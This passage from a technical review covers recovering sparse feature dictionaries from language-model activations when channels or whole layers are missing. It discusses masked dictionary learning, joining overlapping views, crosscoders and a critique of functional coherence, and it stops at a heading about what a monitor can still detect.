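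Artificial networks are easier to study because researchers can collect billions of tokens, which reduces the sampling error that limited the cortical analysis. Researchers can also record a complete layer, delete channels afterwards, and compare each partial view with the whole layer instead of with a larger sample.

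## When different samples or observers reveal different parts

When the missing channels vary at random from sample to sample, every pair of channels eventually appears together, whereas with a fixed gap some pairs never do. Suppose a log keeps each channel of each token independently with probability ρ = 0.25. Both channels of a given pair then appear in one token in 16, or about 62,500 times in a million tokens. Nonnenmacher, Turaga and Macke (2017), in *Extracting low-dimensional dynamics from multiple large-scale neural population recordings*, estimate each covariance from only the time points at which both channels are present. With random masks, this method can estimate the whole covariance matrix, though at ρ = 0.25 the sampling error is about four times that of complete data.

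With random masks, every token has some chance of keeping all its channels, so unlimited data would include unlimited complete activations and, in principle, nothing would stay hidden. But if each channel is kept with probability 1/4, the chance of keeping all 4,096 is about 10⁻²⁴⁶⁶. A practical algorithm therefore has to combine incomplete samples, and rare features provide few samples to combine. If a feature is active on 0.1% of a million tokens, a given pair of its channels is observed together in only about 62 of its 1,000 occurrences.

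The algorithm also has to use the mask. Replacing missing values with zeros multiplies the variance of a zero-mean channel by ρ and the covariance of two such channels by ρ². Correlations are therefore multiplied by ρ, falling from 0.8 to 0.2 in this example, so channels that share a feature look almost unrelated.

### Learning atoms from masked samples

Valeriya Naumova and Karin Schnass give an algorithm of this kind in *Dictionary Learning from Incomplete Data*. Let M be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each channel present in a sample and a 0 for each missing one, so that Mx is the activation with its gaps set to zero. Each round starts from the current atoms and has four steps:

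1. For each sample, truncate every atom to the channels present and compute the score |⟨Mdᵢ, Mx⟩| / ‖Mdᵢ‖. Select the k atoms with the highest scores.
2. For each selected atom, take the part of Mx that the k truncated atoms together fail to explain, and add back the part that this atom explains alone. Reverse the sign if the atom's inner product with the sample is negative.
3. Add up these vectors over all the samples that selected the atom. Count how often each channel was present in those samples.
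4. Divide each coordinate of the sum by its count, and rescale the result to unit length.

The division in the last step corrects for some channels being observed less often than others. Suppose an atom (0.6, 0.8) is active with strength 1, and the first channel is present in 200 of its samples and the second in 100. The sums are 120 and 80, which form a vector 34° from the first channel's axis, while the true atom lies at 53°. Dividing each sum by its count restores 0.6 and 0.8. If a channel is missing from every sample, its count is zero, and the algorithm can learn only the truncated atom.

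Without the division by ‖Mdᵢ‖ in the first step, an atom that has lost little of its length can outscore one that fits the sample better. When Naumova and Schnass added this normalisation to an older method for filling gaps in images, reconstruction quality rose by up to 2.9 decibels with 70% of the pixels missing.

A component present in nearly every sample, such as the mean activation, may overlap with the atoms when channels are missing, even if it is orthogonal to all of them in complete data. For each sample, the algorithm therefore truncates this component to the observed channels and projects it out. If the mean is constant, subtracting each channel's average over the samples that include that channel should be enough.

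The main tests used 256 channels, six active atoms per signal and 100,000 new signals per round. One dictionary had 384 random atoms, and the other came from a standard set of cosine waves. An atom counted as recovered if its absolute cosine with a learned atom was at least 0.99. When started from random atoms, the algorithm recovered more than 95% of the true atoms in all but two settings, whereas a version that ignored the masks failed completely when about 60% of the data was missing. Using the mask helped most when some channels were missing more often than others. These results are encouraging for modest amounts of superposition, but the paper doesn't prove that the algorithm converges.

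Naumova and Schnass assume that no atom has most of its weight on a few channels. They show why varying the masks may not be enough without this assumption. Suppose each atom has weight on just two neighbouring channels, with opposite signs. If five atoms are active and 60% of the entries are missing, only about four of the ten non-zero entries remain on average. Five one-channel atoms can reproduce these exactly, so a sparsity criterion does not favour the true atoms. The data still contain the negative correlation between neighbouring channels, but the learner would have to test for it. In practice, the algorithm worked even with quite concentrated atoms. With 64% of entries missing, recovery fell below 94% only when each atom had its weight on about four of the 256 channels.

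### A guarantee for random masks

Nguyen and colleagues prove that a different algorithm comes close to the true dictionary in polynomial time when masks keep each entry independently with probability ρ. The number of atoms n may exceed the number of channels m, but only by a constant factor. The proof assumes that each code has k active atoms, that every set of k atoms is equally likely, and that the active entries are pairwise independent, with variance one and a known minimum magnitude. The atoms must also be nearly orthogonal, with no coordinate larger than a constant times 1/√m, and the dictionary as a whole must not stretch any vector too much.

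The last requirement, called democracy, is that the atoms stay nearly orthogonal on every subset of at least √m channels. This is too strong, because two random atoms with entries of ±1/√m agree in sign on about half the channels, so they are identical there. Since the masks are random, the proof probably needs the property only for typical subsets, where it is much more plausible.

The algorithm refines a rough initial dictionary. It estimates each code by taking inner products between the atoms and the masked sample, dividing them by ρ to compensate for the missing terms, and setting small values to zero. It then adjusts the atoms to reduce the error on the observed entries. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor, which is of order k/(ρm) with unlimited samples. The proof requires ρ to be at least 1/(k + 1), so this stage can work with very few observed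 entries.

Finding the initial dictionary is harder, and Nguyen and colleagues need some complete samples to do it. Suppose two complete samples u and v share exactly one active atom, and each masked sample y is given the weight ⟨y, u⟩⟨y, v⟩. Samples that contain the shared atom then dominate the weighted covariance matrix, so its leading singular vector lies close to that atom. If u and v also had gaps, their inner products with y would be much less informative. The method needs about n complete samples and nk/ρ⁴ masked ones, up to logarithmic factors. Nguyen and colleagues do not know how to avoid the complete samples, but these would be easy to collect from a language model. At 8 kilobytes per activation, 16,384 of them take about 134 megabytes.

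Keeping a random quarter of the entries (ρ = 0.25) multiplies the required number of samples by 256. For 16,384 atoms and k = 32, nk/ρ⁴ is about 134 million, compared with the 10¹⁰⁵ samples in Garfinkle and Hillar's general bound. The smaller number depends on much stronger assumptions. The theorem requires k to be at most a small constant times ρ√m / log m. With 4,096 channels, that expression is 1.9 at ρ = 0.25 and 7.7 with complete data, so the guarantee doesn't cover k = 32 or other typical SAE settings.

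The experiments used a random dictionary of 256 atoms in 256 channels, with six atoms active per sample and 5,000 complete samples for the first stage. The algorithm recovered the dictionary at observation rates of 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.4, success rose sharply at around 10,000 masked samples. Success meant a total distance below 6 between the learned and true matrices, or an average cosine of at least 0.93 for unit-length atoms. This is a looser standard than the 0.99 that Naumova and Schnass used. The experiments also did not test superposition, because the dictionary had only as many atoms as channels.

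### Joining two overlapping views

Sometimes there are only a few different masks, each applied to a long recording. For example, neuroscientists may move a microscope from one part of a brain to another, or two auditors of a language model might each receive a different set of channels. Many pairs of channels then never appear in the same recording, so the observers have to infer how the two channels in each of those pairs are related.

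Suppose q factors influence both views, and each observer has enough channels to estimate the loadings up to a change of coordinates. Let Λ_A and Λ_B be the two estimates, restricted to the channels that both observers have. The observers need a matrix T such that

Λ_A = Λ_B T.

If the shared channels' loadings have rank q, this equation has only one solution, and T converts all of B's loadings into A's coordinates. Rank q requires at least q shared channels. Nonnenmacher and colleagues credit this condition to earlier work by Bishop and Yu.

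In the following example there are two factors. Observer A's estimate happens to equal the true loadings, while B's is rotated by 90°.

| Channel | Who has it | True loadings | B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (0.8, 0) | none |
| 5 | both | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.6) |
| 6 | both | (0, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0) |
| 10 | B | (0.5, 0.3) | (−0.3, 0.5) |

Only one linear map takes B's estimates for channels 5 and 6 to A's, and it turns (x, y) into (y, −x). It takes B's estimate for channel 10 to (0.5, 0.3). The covariance between channels 1 and 10 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, although no sample contains both channels.

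If the loadings of channel 6 are instead (0.3, 0), the two shared channels both depend only on the first factor, so their loadings have rank 1. Suppose A also has a channel 2 with loadings (0, 0.7). Its covariance with channel 10 is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Reversing the sign of B's second factor changes nothing that either observer can measure, but it changes this covariance to −0.21. The observers also can't tell whether their second factors are the same. If the factors are different but correlated, the covariance could be anything between these two values. Neither more samples nor more shared channels that depend only on the first factor would determine it.

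Measurements at successive times can supply the missing information. Suppose the first factor's next value is 0.9 times its present value plus 0.2 times the present value of the second. Channel 5 then depends on the present factors through (0.6, 0) now and through (0.54, 0.12) one step later. These two vectors are linearly independent, so a single shared channel is enough to determine T. Nonnenmacher and colleagues state the general condition for linear dynamics, which is that the matrix stacking the shared loadings at successive time lags must have rank q. If the two factors in this example evolved separately, the later loadings would be multiples of the first, and the sign ambiguity would remain.

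In one simulation, ten latent variables drove 1,000 neurons, which were recorded in two overlapping groups. A method that fits covariances at several time lags gave good estimates over a wide range of overlaps. Applying this idea to a language model would require some regular relation between activations at successive tokens, which would have to be tested first.

Sparse dictionaries should be easier to join than factor models because there is no rotation to resolve. If each view determines its truncated atoms up to order and scale, the observers only have to match them. If A has an atom with shared coordinates (0.3, 0.4) and B has one with (0.6, 0.8), B's is probably the same atom at twice the scale. Without noise, two shared channels could be enough to match any number of atoms, provided that no atom is zero on both channels and no two atoms are parallel there. With real atoms, there are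 errors and chance matches, so a reliable match would require many more shared channels, or a comparison of codes if both observers log the same tokens.

### What simultaneous views have in common

When every observer records the same inputs, the views can reveal shared latent variables even if they have no channels in common and depend on those variables nonlinearly. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) prove such a result in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, for views that each depend on some of the latent variables. The latent variables may depend on one another, but their joint density must be smooth and positive almost everywhere. Each view must be a smooth, invertible function of the latent variables it depends on, with a smooth inverse. A view may therefore omit some latent variables, but it must fully determine the rest.

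Let c be the variables that influence every view. For each view xᵥ, train an encoder gᵥ whose output has as many coordinates as c, each between 0 and 1. The encoders minimise

Σ E‖gᵥ(xᵥ) − g_w(x_w)‖ − Σ H(gᵥ(xᵥ)),

where the first sum runs over pairs of views and H is entropy, a measure of how widely the outputs spread. The first term makes the encoders agree, so none of them can use information that another view lacks. On its own, it would also be satisfied if every encoder produced a constant. The entropy term prevents this, because entropy is highest when the outputs fill the available cube evenly. The theorem says that each encoder's output is then h(c) for some smooth, invertible function h.

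In that case the encoder identifies c as a block. Its output contains all the information in c and nothing else, but a single output coordinate need not correspond to a single variable. This is because, given one solution, applying the same smooth, volume-preserving distortion of the cube to every encoder's output can mix the variables thoroughly. The loss doesn't change, since the outputs still match across encoders and still fill the cube evenly.

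Adding views can split a block into smaller ones. One of the paper's examples has six latent variables and four views, each of which depends on five of the variables. The first two views share variables 1, 2, 3 and 5, while the first and third share 1, 2, 3 and 4. The intersection of these two blocks, variables 1, 2 and 3, can then be identified as a block. All four views share only 1 and 2, so variable 3 can be isolated if it is independent of those two. Comparing views cannot separate variables 1 and 2, because both influence every view.

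Yao and colleagues tested this example with normally distributed variables and randomly initialised, invertible networks as the views. When the variables were independent, the learned outputs explained almost all the variance of the shared variables and almost none of the others. This test closely matches the theorem's assumptions, so it checks the mathematics more than it provides evidence about real data. A second test, on pairs of images, measured how well the learned coordinates separated individual factors, where 1 is perfect separation. Their method scored 0.42 and 0.30 on two datasets, against 0.11 and 0.09 for an earlier method. A third experiment used two images and a caption, and a single training run reproduced the results of two earlier studies, each limited to two views. In that run, the researchers specified for the encoders which variables the views shared.

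Feature dictionaries fit those assumptions poorly. Each feature in a sparse code is exactly zero most of the time, so the code lacks the positive density they require. A view with fewer channels than independently varying features also cannot be a smooth, invertible function of those features. Where the assumptions hold, two large random subsets of one layer's channels probably depend on nearly the same features. The shared block then contains almost all the features, so showing that it can be identified adds little. The theorem is more useful when the views differ in content, as an image and its caption do.

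### Masks in recordings of brain activity

*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) gives another result, for masks that change between recordings of the same system. The paper studies latent states that evolve over time and produce the measured activity through a function called the decoder. In the human data, electrical stimulation saturates the electrodes at the stimulated site, so the researchers mask those channels for the whole trial.

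The mask must be known and must depend only on observed external variables. The measurement noise must be independent of those variables and the latent states taken together. Stimulation can change both the activity and the mask without violating these assumptions, because the observer knows which site was stimulated. Under these assumptions, a first proposition shows that the observer can still recover the distribution of the noise-free signal in the unmasked channels if the noise is additive and has a density and a characteristic function (the Fourier transform of its distribution) that is never zero. Normally distributed noise with a non-singular covariance matrix meets these conditions.

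Proposition 7 concerns the latent states. It applies to any two models that produce the same noise-free signals and both satisfy the following conditions:

- The decoder is injective, meaning that different latent states always produce different signals. The decoder and its inverse are continuously differentiable.
- Each latent state depends on the previous one through a continuously differentiable function, plus normally distributed noise with a positive definite covariance matrix.
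- At one latent state or more, the matrix of derivatives of that function has full rank.
- For every mask, the data include transitions without stimulation.
- For every mask, the decoder restricted to the remaining channels is still injective, and it and its inverse are still continuously differentiable.
- For every pair of masks, the decoder restricted to the channels that remain under both is injective.

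The same affine map (an invertible linear map plus a shift) then relates the two models' latent states under every mask. Suitable interventions can reduce the remaining ambiguity to the order, scale and shift of the individual latent variables.

The proof first treats each mask separately, which gives each mask its own affine map. On the channels common to two masks, both maps must lead to the same signal, and since the decoder is injective there, the maps must be equal. With a linear decoder, the condition on pairs is that the loadings of the common channels have rank equal to the number of latent variables, the same condition that let the two observers join their views. The proof would also work if only a chain of sufficiently overlapping pairs connected all the masks, since equality carries over from one pair to the next.

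Tolle and colleagues argue that the injectivity conditions are plausible in their human recordings, but they do not prove that the conditions hold. The recordings come from one patient and have 99 channels, and the model has 25 latent variables. Each mask removes two channels, so any two masks leave at least 95 in common. The conditions would fail only if the few masked channels held information about the latent state that all the others lacked. The researchers concede that this is possible, because the masked electrodes are closest to the stimulated tissue, but consider it unlikely, because other electrodes on the same shaft remain and stimulation also affects distant channels. Having many more shared channels than latent variables supports their argument but doesn't prove it, since all the shared channels could lack information about the same latent direction.

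If a log used heavier masking, with each mask keeping a random quarter of 4,096 channels, two masks would share about 256. A linear decoder could then be injective on the shared channels only if there were at most about 256 latent variables, far fewer than the features in a typical SAE. Sparse codes might be recoverable from fewer channels than variables, as in the uniqueness theorems for dictionaries, but Proposition 7 does not cover them. The latent states in Proposition 7 are normally distributed around their predicted values, so they are almost never exactly zero.

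### When the activation determines the mask

None of these results apply if the activation determines which channels are missing. This could easily happen in practice, because an obvious way to compress a log is to keep only the largest values. Naumova and Schnass point out that an atom is unrecoverable if its presence always triggers the same mask and that mask distorts it.

In an example with two channels, the features are d = (0.8, 0.6) and e = (0, 1), and each is either active with strength 1 or inactive. The log keeps only the larger of the two channel values for each token.

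| Active features | Activation | Logged value |
|---|---|---|
| d | (0.8, 0.6) | channel 1: 0.8 |
| e | (0, 1) | channel 2: 1 |
| d and e | (0.8, 1.6) | channel 2: 1.6 |

If the three kinds of token are equally common, channel 1 appears in a third of the log and channel 2 in the rest. Although neither channel seems neglected, the two never appear together, and channel 2 is always missing when d is active alone. An algorithm that treats the gaps as random could fit the whole log with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1). It would then miss d whenever e was also active and overestimate the average strength of e as 1.3.

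A better algorithm could use the fact that the missing value must be smaller than the logged one. In tokens where only d is active, this means that d's second coordinate is smaller in size than its first, so d lies within 45° of the first channel's axis. More tokens of this kind would add no further information. The value of 1.6 is some evidence that something besides e contributes to channel 2, but if strengths varied, it could equally be a strong occurrence of e alone.

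Random masks would avoid the problem. If the log kept each channel with probability one-half, regardless of its value, it would contain the pair (0.8, 0.6) for a quarter of the tokens with only d active. Saving the largest values is particularly wasteful in a residual stream with massive activations, because the same few coordinates could fill much of the log for many tokens. An engineer who still wants the largest values could also save a random set of channels and record which ones were random. An observer could then learn the dictionary from the random set alone, because its mask does not depend on the activation, and then use the largest values to estimate the codes.

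## When whole layers are missing

An observer who has one layer out of eight lacks seven-eighths of the activations, but the observed layer may hold much of the information in the missing ones. The residual stream is a running total, so whatever layer 3 writes is still there at layer 6 unless a layer in between cancels it.

The earlier results on missing channels still apply if we concatenate one token's activations from all layers into a single vector. A missing layer is then a missing block of channels, and each joint atom has one part per layer. If a unit-length joint atom is split into parts of equal norm across eight layers and only one of those layers is observed, its retained norm is √(1/8), or about 0.35.

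### What a single layer shows

Suppose layer 3 writes a feature to the residual stream and no later layer changes it. A dictionary for layer 2 has no atom for this feature, while dictionaries for layers 3 to 8 can each have one, all with the same direction. An observer who has activations from any one of those six layers can find the feature.

A feature can also stay in the stream but change direction. If a feature points along (1, 0) at layer 5, and layer 6 adds (−0.4, 0.8) whenever it is active, its new direction is (0.6, 0.8). Dictionaries for the two layers can both contain the feature, but the cosine between their atoms is 0.6, so matching with a threshold of 0.7 would miss the pair. Comparing the atoms' codes on the same tokens would find it.

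Several layers may also build a feature jointly. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that two consecutive layers are almost parallel branches, so a network could split a single step of computation between them. They call one possible result cross-layer superposition. For example, one channel of the MLP output might hold f₁ + f₂ at layer 5, and another might hold f₁ − f₂ at layer 6. Half the sum of the two channels is f₁ and half the difference is f₂, but neither channel alone separates the features, so a dictionary for the MLP output of layer 5 would merge them.

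The residual stream after layer 6 contains both outputs. If the two layers write along different directions, an observer of the stream can recover both features. If they write along the same direction, the outputs add up to 2f₁ and f₂ disappears.

### Matching dictionaries from different layers

The simplest way to look for persistent features is to train a separate SAE on each layer and match atoms across layers. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which most residual-stream features changed little between layers. To trace a feature's origins, the paper takes the inner product of every atom at one layer with every encoder vector at another. A large value means the earlier atom tends to activate the later one. The calculation uses only the SAEs' weights, so it can miss a feature that is rewritten by a layer in between.

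*Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) also matches features using only the weights. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, match quality depended on the SAEs' sparsity, and matching became harder when more than 100 features were active. A missing match between two layers may therefore result from the SAE settings.

Features that keep their direction across layers also tend to keep their meaning. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared automatically generated explanations of matched features in different layers. The average similarity between explanations was 0.682 for pairs with very similar directions and 0.157 for pairs with weakly similar directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the averages were 0.61 and 0.32. But the most persistent features were overwhelmingly detectors of single tokens, such as the names "Cruz" and "Matt". The input embedding already identifies the token,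 and two explanations that name the same token will look alike, so these results are weaker evidence about abstract features.

Another approach is to train one SAE on the vectors from every layer, as in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024). In larger models, adjacent layers were more similar and features were active at more layers. Missing layers do not affect this SAE's code for the others, because it reads one layer's vector at a time. However, it needs more than one atom for a feature whose direction changes substantially across layers.

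### The crosscoder

A crosscoder gives each feature a single activation for all layers but a separate direction in each. Its encoder and decoder are

z = ReLU(Σ W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ) + b_enc) and x̂(ℓ) = W_dec(ℓ) z + b_dec(ℓ),

where x(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ and the sum runs over the layers. One entry of the code, together with its atoms in all the layers, is called a latent. With dᵢ(ℓ) for the atom of latent i at layer ℓ, the loss is

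Σ_ℓ ‖x(ℓ) − x̂(ℓ)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ Σ_ℓ ‖dᵢ(ℓ)‖.

The atoms do not have unit length, because their norms are meant to show how strongly the feature is present at each layer.

The penalty adds up the norms from the different layers. Suppose a feature has strength a at each of L layers, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength s at each. The loss is then L(a − s)² + λLs, which is minimized at s = a − λ/2 for any L. Retraining with fewer layers therefore does not change the threshold for this feature.

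Lindsey and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the sum of the norms with the square root of the sum of their squares. The minimum is then at s = a − λ/(2√L), so the threshold rises as layers disappear. A feature with a = 0.3λ would have a latent if the observer had three or more layers, but not with two.

Lindsey and colleagues used the first version on all 18 layers of a language model. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, which is evidence that the layers contain a lot of redundant structure. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

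Most of the crosscoder's features were strongest at one layer and weakened, often gradually, on either side of it. Many had substantial norms in most or all layers. A gradual rise could mean that several layers build the feature together, or that one layer produces it and the next amplifies it. Most features' directions were far more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even where the norm remained large. Lindsey and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

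The drift could be consistent with the earlier finding that features change little from one layer to the next. If each layer turns a feature by 26° in a new direction, its atoms in adjacent layers have a cosine of 0.9, but its atoms five layers apart have a cosine of about 0.59. The feature could therefore appear to persist when matched layer by layer but not when distant layers are compared directly.

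Which layers an observer needs also depends on the type of crosscoder. The version above is acausal. Barez and colleagues explain that an acausal crosscoder can read from any layer regardless of order. Lindsey and colleagues tested one causal version in which each latent reads from a single layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. With this version, an observer without layer 5 loses the latents that read from layer 5 but can compute all the others exactly. However, it needed a dictionary three to four times as large to perform as well as the acausal version.

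### Where a latent writes and where it reads

A latent's decoder norms can be large in every layer even if its encoder depends on only one. The decoder has to reconstruct a persistent feature wherever it appears, but the encoder can rely on the layer where the feature is easiest to detect. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) measured decoder norms and encoder dependence separately.

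The crosscoders had 16,384 latents and were trained on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, using eight residual-stream layers from the middle of each model. They used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across each batch, set to an average of 64 active latents per token. Training used 300 million tokens for GPT-2 and 500 million for each of the others.

Norm coherence is the sum of a latent's decoder norms over the layers, divided by the largest of them. It ranges from 1, when one layer has all the weight, to 8, when the norms are equal. Functional coherence replaces the norms with the effects of removing layers. For each layer ℓ, the researchers set that layer's activation to zero at the crosscoder's input and calculated the average relative change in the latent:

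S(ℓ) = E |(z − z without ℓ) / (z + ε)|,

where ε is 10⁻⁸. Functional coherence is the sum of the eight values of S divided by the largest. If removing one layer costs a latent 80% of its activation and removing each of two others costs 10%, its functional coherence is 1.25.

On Pythia-410M, the standard crosscoder's norm coherence averaged more than 7, but its functional coherence averaged only about 2. The two scores could also differ for individual latents. In one of the modified crosscoders described below, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a digit detector scored 5.8 on norm coherence and 1.0 on functional coherence, while a latent for US states and cities scored 6.7 and 6.9.

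Demou and colleagues treat low functional coherence as a failure to learn cross-layer features. This is a reasonable criticism of the encoder, but it does not show that the feature is confined to one or two layers. If the digit feature persists in the stream, an observer without access to the layer the encoder reads could train a new encoder on another layer. Functional coherence therefore describes how a trained crosscoder responds to incomplete input, but does not predict which features a retrained dictionary would recover.

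### Factorised weights and random layer masking

To make latents depend on more layers, Demou and colleagues changed both the weights and the training. In a standard crosscoder, the encoder and decoder each have an independent weight for every combination of channel, latent and layer. A factorised crosscoder computes each weight as the trace of the product of three small matrices, one for the channel, one for the latent and one for the layer. All latents therefore share the same eight layer matrices. Demou and colleagues chose the matrix sizes so that the total number of parameters matched the standard crosscoder's.

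They also masked layers at random during training. For every token, each layer's input had a 5% chance of being set to zero, and the crosscoder still had to reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of the tokens lost at least one layer. A latent that reads only layer 3 fails whenever layer 3 is masked, while one that reads several layers can still help with the reconstruction.

On Pythia-410M, average functional coherence stayed at about 2 with either factorised weights or masking alone, and roughly doubled with both. Demou and colleagues argue that masking a standard crosscoder only adjusts the weights of layers that a latent already uses, whereas shared factors spread each adjustment to other layers. This explanation seems incomplete, because the other layers' encoder weights also receive a gradient whenever the latent is active, but that does not affect the measured difference.

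Masking clearly made the crosscoders less useful for monitoring. The researchers tested them on six classification tasks, including topic, language and sentiment. For each class, they chose the single latent that best identified it and calculated that latent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Model | Per-layer SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
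|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Factorisation accounts for all of the improvement over the standard crosscoder, and masking reverses part of it. On Gemma, masking lowered the score by 8.9 points, although reconstruction error rose only from 2.03 to 2.07. More masking made the trade-off steeper. In tests on Pythia-410M with masking rates of up to 10%, functional coherence reached about 4, while F1 fell by up to 14 points.

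Each result in the table comes from one training run, so the exact differences are uncertain. The direction is more credible, because masking lowered F1 in all four models and did so again with a simpler type of factorisation. With that simpler type, however, the masked crosscoder scored 65.4 on Gemma and the SAEs scored 64.8, which is too small a gap between single runs to be good evidence of an advantage.

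Demou and colleagues also asked a language model to judge whether each latent stood for a meaningful concept or a surface pattern such as punctuation. On Gemma, the number of meaningful latents rose from 405 in the standard crosscoder to 3,319 in the factorised and masked one. Because the second crosscoder adds both factorisation and masking, the comparison does not show that masking caused the increase. The researchers warn that the judge is not always reliable.

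These tests include no F1 scores for input with a missing layer, where masking ought to help. A masked crosscoder could score lower than an unmasked one on complete input but higher when a layer is missing. For an observer who expects gaps, the comparison with a layer missing would matter more than the scores in the table.

### Even dependence is not redundancy

High functional coherence does not necessarily protect a latent against missing layers. Suppose, for example, that a latent adds up contributions from eight layers, and its activation is the amount by which the total exceeds 1.5. An "even" latent receives 0.25 from each layer. A "concentrated" one receives 1.8 from a main layer and 0.2 in total from the other seven. Both have a total of 2 and an activation of 0.5.

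| | Even latent | Concentrated latent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of activation without the main layer | 50% (no main layer) | 100% |
| Loss without any one other layer | 50% | 6% |
| Average loss over the eight cases | 50% | 17.5% |
| Functional coherence | 8 | 1.4 |

The even latent has the highest possible coherence, yet it loses half its activation when any one layer is missing and becomes inactive when any two are. The concentrated latent barely changes in seven of the eight single-layer cases, and losing two of its minor layers reduces its activation by only 11%.

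Functional coherence cannot show this difference because it is a ratio, so the size of the losses cancels out. With a threshold of zero, the even latent would lose only 12.5% of its activation per missing layer, and its coherence would still be 8. A study of missing layers should therefore report the individual values of S. The largest value is the average damage from removing the layer whose absence does the most harm, and the mean of the values is the expected damage when one layer, chosen uniformly at random, is missing.

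The damage is easier to repair when a latent depends evenly on the layers, if the observer knows which layers are missing. With seven of the eight layers, the even latent's total is 1.75, and multiplying it by 8/7 restores the original 2. The concentrated latent can't be restored this way without its main layer, because only 0.2 of its total remains. The example also keeps the threshold fixed. Under BatchTopK, the threshold would fall if most latents lost input at once, so the even latent might lose less than half.

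Setting a layer to zero could also distort functional coherence, because it removes the layer's average activation as well as anything specific to the input. Suppose a layer contributes a constant 1 to a latent's total, and the encoder's bias subtracts 1 to compensate. That layer carries no information about the feature, but zeroing it can switch the latent off. Replacing the layer with its average activation would avoid this problem.

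The other difficulty is the division by z + ε. If a latent is inactive on the complete input but reaches 0.5 when a layer is missing, the relative change for that input is 50 million. The published formula includes every input, so a few such inputs could dominate the average.

### Latents that only appear to be shared

Decoder norms can also make unrelated features look like one shared feature. A crosscoder treats each layer or model as a separate source, and researchers commonly call a latent shared if its decoder norms are similar across sources. Similar norms do not guarantee that the decoder directions agree or that the latent stands for the same thing in each source.

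Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared a small dense language model with a small mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. A standard crosscoder on the third layer of both models classified many latents as shared even though the cosine between each latent's two atoms was near zero. They then forced some latents to use the same atom in both models. Those latents had cosines near 1 by design, but other latents with similar norms still had atoms that pointed in different directions, some with cosines near −1.

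Two latents with opposite directions in one model can hide a feature that exists only in the other. Suppose one latent writes d to both models, and another writes d to the first model and −d to the second. When both are active with strength 1, their contributions sum to 2d in the first model and zero in the second. Each latent looks shared because its norms are equal in the two models, but together they represent a feature of the first model alone. The same can happen with two layers of one model, so an observer who relies on the norms might conclude that a feature persists into a layer where it is absent.

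However, disagreeing directions do not prove false sharing. Chaudhari and colleagues trained their two models independently, so the models may use different coordinates. If the second model were an exact rotated copy of the first, every feature would be shared, but most cosines could still be near zero. The evidence of false sharing would be stronger if the latents also represented different things in the two models.

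*SharedSAE* (2026), for example, uses one dictionary for four language models. Its atoms all have unit length, so relative norms carry no information. Directions agreed only modestly between models, with a similarity score of 0.34 against 0.17 for shuffled pairs. Yet the codes transferred fairly well. When an input was encoded with one model and decoded into another, the share of next-token performance that the reconstruction preserved fell by only about 0.015, although the output distribution moved roughly twice as far from the original.

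Directions are more informative when the sources have a common origin. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares a base model with its alignment-trained version and classifies each latent by its share of the decoder norm and the angle between its two atoms. Layers of one residual stream also have common coordinates, but features can drift between layers, so a better test is to compute a latent's activation from each layer separately and compare the results on the same tokens.

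A latent can also be present in several sources but matter in only one. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on checkpoints from different stages of a model's training. They estimated how much removing each latent would change the model's preference for the correct verb form, and compared these effects across checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, one latent for compound nouns had a measured effect at the checkpoint after 4 billion tokens, but none at those after 1 billion or 286 billion. A similar estimate for each layer could show where a persistent feature affects the output, which decoder norms do not show.

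### Training with layers left out

None of these experiments counts how many features of a dictionary trained on all the layers reappear in one trained with some layers removed. The closest is a test by Lindsey and colleagues in which each latent could read and reconstruct only a window of K neighbouring layers. The loss improved fairly steadily as K grew from one layer to the whole model, without levelling off. This suggests that layers share useful structure over many distances. But every layer was still present in training, and the total loss cannot be used to tell which features depended on the wider windows.

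One direct test would be to train several crosscoders on eight layers and several on seven, then make the same three comparisons as for missing channels. Matching would use both the latents' codes and their atoms in the seven shared layers.

Reconstruction quality also needs checking at each layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a crosscoder with 1,536 latents that read from 17 places in a 33-million-parameter model. Fidelity is 1 if replacing an MLP's output with its reconstruction does not harm the model's predictions, and 0 if it harms them as much as deleting the output. It fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. Such a crosscoder's dictionary could lack a last-layer feature even though the observer had access to every layer.

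Some of the poor fit may come from differences in scale, because a source with very large activations dominates the joint error. Lindsey and colleagues normalise each layer to prevent this. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also excludes from the loss any vector more than twice as long as the median in its batch. This rule was necessary mainly for a Qwen model, where some vectors were ten times the median length, especially at the first token. A crosscoder trained this way may represent such tokens poorly, whichever layers the observer has.

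A simpler control is to predict the missing layer from the observed ones with linear regression. SharedSAE makes a similar comparison between models, where a linear map explained 61% of the variance and the shared code explained 73%. If a linear map from layer 5 predicts layer 6 almost perfectly, most of the variance in layer 6 is redundant. Detecting the loss of rare features would require measuring the prediction error separately on the tokens where each feature is active.

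## What a monitor can still detect

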